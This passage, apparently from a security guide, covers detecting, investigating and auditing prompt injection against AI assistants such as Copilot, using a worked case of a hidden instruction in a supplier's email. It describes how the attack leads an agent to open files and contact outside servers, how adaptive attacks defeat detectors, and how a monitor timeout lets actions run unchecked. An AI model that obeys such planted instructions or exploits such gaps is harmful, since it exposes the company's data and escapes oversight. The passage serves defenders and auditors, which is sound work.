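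A Copilot customer would get that result from Copilot's records alone. Microsoft's list of columns for Sentinel's Copilot table includes the user's IP address but no outside address that Copilot contacted. The proxy or EDR could supply the outside address only if the request left from the company's own network or machines.

In the example trace, the rule would match at 09:12:44.4, when the assistant connects to the outside server, which is too late to stop the 412 bytes from leaving. To stop them, the rule would have to run on the tool call at 09:12:44.0, in software that can hold the call.

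The rule would also miss EchoLeak, where the user's browser made the connection and the host was a familiar Microsoft service.

### Checks against the user's request

A request check compares each proposed action with the agent's intended use before the action runs. In January 2026, Microsoft recommended such checks because a manipulated agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions.

Copilot Studio can send an agent's plan to an outside monitor. According to Microsoft, the monitor receives the user's prompt and chat history, the tool and its input values, and the IDs of the agent, user and organisation. The monitor can be Defender, another vendor's product or one the customer has built. If the monitor blocks the action, the user gets a message, and if the monitor is Defender, an alert also appears in the Defender portal.

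For the supplier request, the monitor would receive a request to summarise emails and a proposal to open a spreadsheet. It could detect the mismatch without the text of the payment reminder. But Microsoft does not list retrieved emails among the monitor's inputs, so the analyst might have to find the reminder herself.

The monitor has one second to answer. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that if no answer arrives in time, the agent continues as if the action had been approved. A slow or overloaded monitor leaves actions unchecked, so the SOC should record every timeout. One second is too short for most influence-based guards, which have to run the model again.

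Cohen (2025), in *Protect Copilot Studio AI Agents in Real Time with Microsoft Defender*, writes that most single alerts of this kind need no immediate response because Defender has already stopped the action. Defender groups related alerts into one incident and flags repeated attempts. Not responding immediately is sensible for the blocked action, but an analyst should still check whether the agent did anything harmful earlier in the request.

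On employees' computers, Microsoft Defender can scan the user's prompt to an agent, each tool call before it runs, and each tool's response. This works only if the agent supports hooks, which are points where other software can inspect its work. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot both do. Scanning a tool's response could catch the hidden paragraph before the model acts on it. If the paragraph gets through, scanning the next tool calls could still catch a harmful one before it runs.

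### Microsoft's March 2026 guidance

Microsoft's post on prompt abuse applies a five-step playbook to the case of the finance analyst whose AI tool slanted a news summary because of an instruction hidden in a link. The post does not discuss other vendors' products, so the last column here is inferred from what each tool does.

| Step | What the security team does | Microsoft products named | Whether it needs them |
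| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain visibility | Finds unapproved AI tools and the sensitive files in the workflow | Defender for Cloud Apps, Purview | No; proxy logs and other discovery tools can do much of this |
| Monitor prompt activity | Logs use of sensitive data, looks for odd AI behaviour and removes hidden parts of links | Purview DLP, the CloudAppEvents table, Copilot and Foundry guardrails | Partly; the table and the guardrails are Microsoft's own |
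| Secure access | Restricts tools and devices, and blocks unapproved AI tools | Entra ID, Defender for Cloud Apps, DLP | No; other identity and web-filtering products can do this |
| Investigate and respond | Joins AI activity, outside addresses and file access, then blocks accounts or changes permissions | Sentinel, Purview audit logs, Entra ID | Partly; any SIEM can join records, but Copilot's come from Purview |
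| Continuous oversight | Keeps a list of approved tools, extends DLP monitoring and trains users | Defender for Cloud Apps, DLP | No |

The fourth step joins AI activity, outside addresses and file access, much as the supplier rule does. In Microsoft's own scenario, though, it would have little data to join. The tool is unapproved, so Purview may have no record of its prompts, and it opens no internal file and sends no data out. Browsers do not send the part of a link after the "#" to the website, so a proxy's record of the page request would not contain the instruction. The analyst received the link by email, so the original message is the best place to look.

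The playbook's investigation starts from biased or incomplete output, so someone must first notice that the summary is slanted. The third step, blocking the unapproved tool, would have prevented this incident but would not help against the same attack on an approved assistant. Microsoft states that after the second step hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries", but gives no test results to support this. In June 2026, Microsoft published a more detailed playbook with queries and detection patterns for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI services.

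### How many alarms would be false

Attacks are probably rare among ordinary requests, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. As an illustration, suppose that 2 of a company's 100,000 daily requests contain an injection, and that a classifier detects 99% of injected requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. Then

true alarms = 2 × 0.99 = 1.98

false alarms = 99,998 × 0.005 ≈ 500

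precision = 1.98 / (1.98 + 500) ≈ 0.4%.

At five minutes each, the day's alarms would take about 42 hours to check. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. For precision to reach 50%, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 50,000 harmless requests.

These rates are per request, but a classifier often checks one item at a time. If it flagged 0.5% of harmless emails, and its errors were independent, a request for which the assistant read twelve harmless emails would have a 1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 5.8% chance of a false alarm.

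The SOC can reduce false alarms by requiring a second signal, such as a connection to a new outside address. Suppose this signal occurs in 90% of injected requests and 1% of harmless ones, independently of the classifier. Requiring both signals then removes 99% of the classifier's false alarms, but also misses 10% of the injected requests it would have caught.

| Alert requires | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
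| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier alone | 1.98 | 500 | 0.4% |
| Classifier and an independent signal | 1.78 | 5 | 26% |
| Classifier and a signal present in 20% of its false alarms | 1.78 | 100 | 1.8% |

An analyst could easily check seven alarms a day, but the SOC would now miss an attack about once every five days, instead of once every 50 days with the classifier alone.

The last row shows what happens when the two signals make some of the same mistakes. Two text classifiers might both flag a newsletter about prompt injection, so the second would remove few of the first one's false alarms. A new address is a better second signal, but it isn't fully independent of the first, because a request for web research may involve both a lot of outside text and many new addresses.

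### What detectors achieve in tests

The announcements of Defender's email classifier, its Copilot alerts and its Copilot Studio check give no detection or false-alarm rates. Public results for other detectors are worse than the illustrative figures.

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested four publicly available classifiers and three they had trained themselves. On ordinary harmless text, their own three had false-alarm rates of 1.2% to 5.1%. At 100,000 such requests a day, that would be about 1,200 to 5,100 false alarms. They also ran every classifier on harmless text about security and AI, which resembles an attack more closely than ordinary text does.

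*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on web pages, most of which were built around injections found on real websites. Each attacked page had a clean copy. The team, which includes researchers from Perplexity, trained its own detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, so that detector's result is not independent. The detection rates for web pages in this table are approximate because they were calculated from the published accuracy figures.

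| Detector | Test by | Attacks detected | Harmless items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI | Shire and Kim | 86% | 22% of security-related text |
| DeBERTa-PI | Shire and Kim | 94% | 80% of security-related text |
| PromptGuard 2 | Shire and Kim | 37% | 15% of security-related text |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | Shire and Kim | 42% | 18% of security-related text |
| GPT-6 Astra | Chen and colleagues | 97% | 14% of clean pages |
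| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chen and colleagues | 80% | 4% of clean pages |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Its developers | 98% | 1.4% of clean pages |

The security-related text was meant to provoke mistakes, so those rates do not predict false alarms on a typical company's email. They are more relevant to an IT department, whose staff discuss system prompts and vulnerabilities every day. The web-page figures are for HTML pages. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-alarm rate rose to 7.4% on the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, so a company should test a detector on text in the format its assistant receives.

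*BrowseSafe++* also gives an idea of how rare real attacks are among suspicious pages. The researchers started with about 1.09 million distinct pages that a working browser agent had read and that a classifier or a set of text patterns had flagged. Three language models then judged whether each page contained a real injection, and 5.3% passed. The pool mixed pages from both filters, so this figure is not the precision of either one, and the judges could also be wrong.

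A low score from a detector is weak evidence that a text is safe. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines cases in which detectors give real attacks a low probability, so a system that relies on the score lets them through. An analyst should not close the supplier case just because the classifier gave the payment reminder a low score.

Detectors also look better against fixed test attacks than against an attacker who revises the attack after each failure. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a small test of its own detector, which caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none of 20 after the attacker adapted. The detector also increased the number of false alarms on 339 harmless texts from three to thirteen.

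Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, gave attackers knowledge of each defence and up to ten rounds to adapt. They tested 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive a list of the page's elements. In both groups, attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. Some of these defences only add warnings to the agent's instructions. For those that raise alarms, an attack counted as successful only if the harmful action came before the first alarm. Attacks that worked on one agent also transferred to others, so an attacker could practise on a different agent and the target's SOC would not see the failed attempts.

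*BrowseSafe++* tested injections against seven agents without a separate detector. In their original form, the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 31% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% for the other five. A separate check could help, because in 74% of the cases where a model followed one of the original injections, it flagged the page when asked only to classify it.

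The adapted attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 41% of the time when the goal was to change its answer and 8% when the goal was to change something in an application. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. Changing the answer was easier in both cases, and an alert rule based on file access and connections would miss a changed answer.

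## Investigating an incident and auditing an assistant

Suppose Copilot handled the supplier request on 5 October and nobody noticed anything wrong. On 12 October, the SOC runs a new rule over its old audit records and finds an injection flag on the payment reminder. The analyst who opens the case has a week-old record with the IDs of twelve emails and one spreadsheet. She has to work out what happened before more evidence disappears.

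### Preserving the records

RFC 3227, a long-standing guide to collecting digital evidence, advises investigators to start with whatever will vanish soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, propose a similar order for AI systems. The memory of the chips running the model vanishes first, followed by the assembled context and network traffic in transit. Logs, searchable documents and the assistant's stored memories last longer, and the model's weights and training data last longest. The short-lived evidence survives only if someone was already recording it, and the provider usually holds the long-lived evidence.

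After a week, the analyst can still save the following.

| Evidence | How the company could lose it | What the analyst does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and answer | A retention policy expires, or the employee deletes the chat | Puts a hold on the mailbox |
| The twelve emails | The employee deletes them | Uses the same hold and exports the originals |
| Copilot's audit record | It expires | Exports it |
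| "Supplier accounts.xlsx" | Colleagues edit it and old versions expire | Saves the version from 5 October |
| Copilot's stored memories | Copilot or the employee changes them | Exports them |
| The outside web page | The attacker changes it | Saves a copy from an isolated machine |

A legal hold on the employee's mailbox stops the permanent deletion of her Copilot messages. The analyst may still have time to place one even if the company's policy is to delete messages after one day, because Microsoft deletes them in stages. A background job moves an expired message to a hidden folder, which typically takes one to seven days. The message stays there for at least a day, and the job then takes up to another week to erase it. A prompt can therefore remain searchable for 16 days. The chat window does not reliably show what is left, because it can briefly show messages that Microsoft has already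 erased and can hide others that it still stores.

The analyst also has to search broadly enough, because Microsoft gives Copilot messages from different apps different labels, and a search for one label could miss a prompt typed in Excel. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026) explains that memories are a separate type of data from prompts and responses.

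Investigators can also use eDiscovery to delete Copilot messages, for example if an answer contains leaked account numbers. According to Microsoft's *Investigate and delete Copilot activity with eDiscovery*, deletion is limited to ten items per mailbox and requires a separate role. The analyst should export everything before anyone deletes messages.

Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit records for 180 days by default, so the record from 5 October would expire around 3 April 2027. According to *Control 3.1*, an unofficial guide, companies with the more expensive E5 licence keep SharePoint's records for a year. The SharePoint records may not help, because they can omit files that Copilot opened.

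Some evidence may never have been kept. Microsoft's *Configure Retention Policies for AI Prompts and Responses* says that a retention policy does not apply to conversations that predate it, and advises companies to set one before they start using Copilot.

If the assistant had run on the employee's laptop, the analyst could have copied much more. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examined the code of OpenClaw, a personal assistant, and looked for the traces it left at each stage of its work. The study sorts these traces into five groups, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as context, configuration, execution, exchanges with the model, and scheduling. According to the study, the model's randomness affects which traces appear. If an expected trace is missing, the agent may have done the task differently.

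### Reconstructing the request

The audit record gives a single time, 09:12:40, for the whole exchange. Before comparing it with other logs, the analyst converts all the times to the same time zone. If the company is in London, 09:12 on that date is 08:12 UTC, and an hour's error could lead the analyst to link the request to unrelated browsing.

She then retrieves the twelve emails by their IDs and reads their source text, where she finds the hidden paragraph in the payment reminder. She checks the other eleven emails and the spreadsheet for the same web address and other instructions, in case the attacker used more than one document.

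The mail system's checks confirm that the reminder came from a real supplier's domain. An employee there may have written the hidden paragraph, or someone may have taken over the sender's mailbox. The analyst phones the supplier instead of emailing, because an attacker who controls the mailbox could read the email.

Next, she looks for other recipients. An attacker can easily vary the sender and subject, so she searches for the web address and a distinctive phrase from the hidden paragraph. Suppose she finds the text in 40 mailboxes. She checks Copilot's audit records and finds that it accessed nine of those messages. In three of those cases, it also opened a file while serving the same request, so she investigates these three first. Copilot could still retrieve any of the 40 copies, so the mail team should quarantine them all once she has saved the evidence.

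### What to request from the vendor

The analyst still doesn't know whether Copilot loaded the outside address, because the company's proxy would not have seen a request from Microsoft's servers. She should ask Microsoft for:

- the full context of each model run, including the text extracted from the payment reminder
- every tool call, with its time, arguments and result
- any outside address that Microsoft's servers contacted for this request
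- the passage that triggered the injection flag, and whether Copilot removed it before running the model
- the versions of the model and standing instructions in use that morning.

Her first message should ask Microsoft to preserve these records, even if the two companies need weeks to agree on access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that providers have no standard procedure for disclosing such evidence and may update or retire a model before an investigation ends. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record linking an action to the exact model, settings and retrieved material behind it.

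Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and Article 26 requires organisations using those systems to inform the provider and the authorities. These duties would not normally apply to the supplier case, so the company's contract with the vendor matters more. The contract should specify what the vendor will preserve and how quickly it will respond.

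### Separating findings from inferences

Before the vendor replies, the analyst's report might contain these statements.

| Statement | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The payment reminder reached the employee's mailbox | Mail log and original message | Recorded |
| Copilot accessed the reminder and the spreadsheet for this request | Audit record | Recorded |
| The model received the hidden paragraph | Original message and injection flag | Likely; the vendor's copy of the context would settle it |
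| The paragraph led Copilot to open the spreadsheet | The instruction matches the action | Inferred; reruns could strengthen or weaken it |
| Copilot loaded the outside address | The instruction asked for it | Unknown |
| The supplier's employee wrote the paragraph | Sender's address | Unknown |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend stating a level of confidence for each claim. They call their workflow a first scaffold and have not evaluated it on a set of real investigations, but this part is easy to adopt. Stating confidence for each claim keeps readers from assuming that the explanation of why Copilot accessed something is as certain as a well-supported finding about what it accessed.

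The distinction is easy to lose if a language model writes the report. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank to test whether models' conclusions about agent logs were supported by the records the models received. In one case, an agent reads a bill, sends money to the account number on it, and cites an input called "in-3". The log shows that the account number appeared in the bill. To establish that "in-3" refers to the bill, an investigator also needs the table that links the agent's labels to its records.

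GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read 64 cases with and without this table. The questions included which earlier records contained a particular value, such as the account number, and which of those records the agent had cited. In 28 cases, a reader without the table could not tell what the agent had cited, so the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient.

| Result in those 28 cases | Sonnet | Luna |
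| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the table: correctly declined to answer | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: made an unsupported claim | 26 | 21 |
| Unsupported claims that happened to be correct | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: gave a correct, supported answer | 24 | 21 |

Even without the table, Sonnet found every record containing the value in all 64 cases. It went wrong by treating a plausible source as the cited one. The table increased the number of Sonnet's answers that matched the full record from 46 to only 49, but it increased the number justified by the evidence Sonnet had been given from 26 to 49. A test that scored only correctness would not have shown most of this improvement.

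Asking a second model would not reliably catch the problem. Without the table, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer in 11 cases. Even with the table, each gave 15 answers that the evidence did not justify. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels was right in every case, including those where the correct response was to decline to answer.

Yun and colleagues used 13 tasks in one simulated bank and did not test human investigators. They removed the table deliberately, so their results do not show how often real logs lack one. The lesson for the supplier case is to export the identifiers that link each email to its place in the context, and to have ordinary software check any record an AI tool cites. A verified citation would still show only what the assistant cited, which may differ from what influenced it. Breitinger and colleagues similarly advise treating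 a model's output about seized evidence as a hypothesis to verify.

### Tracing an attack through a company's own agent

A company that built its own agent can also examine the source code. Cai and colleagues show why this may be necessary with an example that uses GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that gathers material and writes reports. A user asks whether Nvidia's stock price is going up and receives a report containing false information. The log lists the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model. The analyst can use it to rule out a hallucination or a manipulated web page, so the remaining explanation is a poisoned document in the program's knowledge base.

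She then needs to find the entry point, the function call that brought the malicious text into the program. The source code contains 1,895 possible calls. She can use the log to discard those on irrelevant paths, but 1,518 remain, and checking them by hand would take hours. The log describes steps such as planning a search, whereas the code has functions with names like "load", which could read a web page in one place and a stored document in another.

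Cai and colleagues' tool, Origin, traces how data moves through the code and groups functions by purpose, such as recalling stored information or assembling a prompt. The analyst can ask for every path from stored information to a prompt and on to an action. She picks a likely start and end from the results, then runs a more specific query to find the call.

The researchers tried Origin on eight incidents in five open-source applications. Each time, they narrowed the candidates to a single entry point, which was the correct one. Five incidents took two queries and the other three took four. The broad queries reduced the part of the data map they had to inspect to between 6% and 36% of the whole. These are the researchers' own case studies, so an analyst who didn't help build the tool might need more attempts.

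Origin needs the application's source code, so Copilot customers could not use it because they do not have Copilot's code. Developers also have to label the functions that handle outside or stored information. Origin is designed for applications whose code fixes the order of steps. In agents such as OpenClaw, the model chooses each step as the agent runs, and Cai and colleagues say that code analysis alone generally can't determine which tool brought in the text.

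Even when Origin finds the right line of code, the analyst may not know which document was poisoned. If the program logged the data that line read, she can identify the file and remove it. Otherwise, she knows where developers should add logging.

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, present a method for agents that choose their own steps. It starts with a suspicious action and works backwards through the log. For the supplier attack, with the web request as the suspicious action, it would work like this:

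1. AgentTracer finds the user request that preceded the action and sets aside the rest of the log.
2. It uses the agent's written reasoning to link each tool call to the material behind it. If the agent wrote that it was opening the accounts because the payment reminder asked for this, AgentTracer links the spreadsheet to the reminder.
3. It works out what the user's request allows, including necessary steps the user didn't mention. Summarising emails allows the agent to find and read them, but not to open the accounts or contact a website.
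4. It follows the disallowed calls back to their starting point. If that is outside content, such as the payment reminder, AgentTracer reports it as the source of the injection.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with records of 1,800 ordinary requests. It found the exact line where the malicious text entered in 94.17% of cases. On average, 93.56% of the tool calls it reported as part of an attack were part of one. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry line in 94%, against 76% for the best of five earlier methods and 70% for the coding agent Codex working directly from the logs. The researchers had to rebuild some of the earlier methods from published descriptions.

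Every attack in these tests had succeeded, so the results don't show how often AgentTracer would attribute an action to a harmless email when something else caused it. In 100 logs without attacks, it wrongly marked 3.52% of legitimate steps as outside the user's request, but the researchers did not run the final tracing stage on those logs. That rate excludes 25 of the 394 steps because the agent had strayed from the request in them with no attacker involved. An analyst therefore can't treat a departure from the request as proof of injection.

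AgentTracer also depends on reasoning text, which the vendors' documented exports leave out. In a separate test, Yao and colleagues linked tool calls by time order instead. Accuracy in locating the entry line fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack steps recovered fell from 90% to 59%. AgentTracer does not cover attacks that work without a tool call, such as EchoLeak's image or a slanted summary.

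### Routine audits

The company could have found many of the gaps in the supplier investigation beforehand, though general standards offer limited help with this. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that NIST SP 800-86 and ISO/IEC 27037, two established guides to digital evidence, do not describe prompts, retrieved context or tool-call records in detail. An audit of an assistant therefore has to add its own checks.

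One is to read a sample of transcripts. A random sample is useful for finding faults in the records, but it will rarely find attacks. If 2 of 100,000 requests contain an injection, a sample of 200 has only a 0.4% chance of including either. But if an auditor checks 300 records and none has a missing field, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of records, since

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

To look for attacks, the auditor should instead choose requests in which the assistant read outside content and then opened a sensitive file or contacted a new address.

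The auditor can also compare the assistant's log with the file system's log. For an agent on a laptop, this means matching the files named in its tool calls with the files EDR recorded it opening. If a file appears only in the EDR record, the agent may have a logging fault, or a program it started may have opened the file. If a file appears only in the agent's log, the call may have failed or EDR may have missed it.

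This comparison is weaker for Copilot because SharePoint may not have an independent record of the access. The auditor can instead ask Copilot to summarise a known file, then check whether the audit record names it. Because of the 2025 Copilot fault, the auditor should run this test both with and without asking for a link to the file.

A review of connectors and permissions should list every system the assistant can reach, whose permissions it uses, and whether it can send anything outside the company. In the supplier example, the auditor might ask why an assistant that reads outside emails can load any web address without approval. Microsoft's audit log includes administrators' changes to plugin settings. However, Datadog found similar events missing for Copilot Studio, so the auditor should also compare the current settings with a saved copy. *Control 3.1* advises companies to check which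 Copilot Studio events actually appear in their logs before automating anything that relies on them.

The most direct check is to plant a harmless instruction and see what the company records. The auditor creates a test account with no access to real data and adds a file called "Audit test 4417.xlsx", which contains an unusual word. She sends the account an email with hidden text telling the assistant to open the file and end its answer with the word it finds there. When she asks the assistant to summarise the account's emails, the word will appear in the answer only if the assistant has read the file.

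| Assistant's answer | Audit record | What the auditor learns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contains the word | Names the file | The assistant followed the instruction, and the log recorded the access |
| Contains the word | Does not name the file | An outsider could have the assistant read a file without leaving its name in the log |
| Does not contain the word | Flags the email | The classifier recognised the text, but the test may not have reached the file log |
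| Does not contain the word | Has no flag | The attack failed, but the classifier may have missed it or not run |

If the assistant ignores the planted text, the auditor should ask it directly to open the file. Otherwise, the file is never opened, and a fault in the logging could go unnoticed. A second test can include a web address on the company's own server, which will record any visit even if the vendor's log does not.

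One successful test is weak evidence, because some faults are intermittent. If a fault affects 5% of requests, 20 tests have a 36% chance of missing it. It takes 59 tests to reduce that chance to 5%. The auditor should repeat the tests regularly, since some of the events Datadog found missing disappeared again after Microsoft had fixed the problem.

Only the test account should have access to the planted email and file, because colleagues' assistants might otherwise retrieve them. If the SOC's manager knows about the test but the analysts on duty do not, the test can also show whether an alert reaches the analysts and how long they take to find the email.
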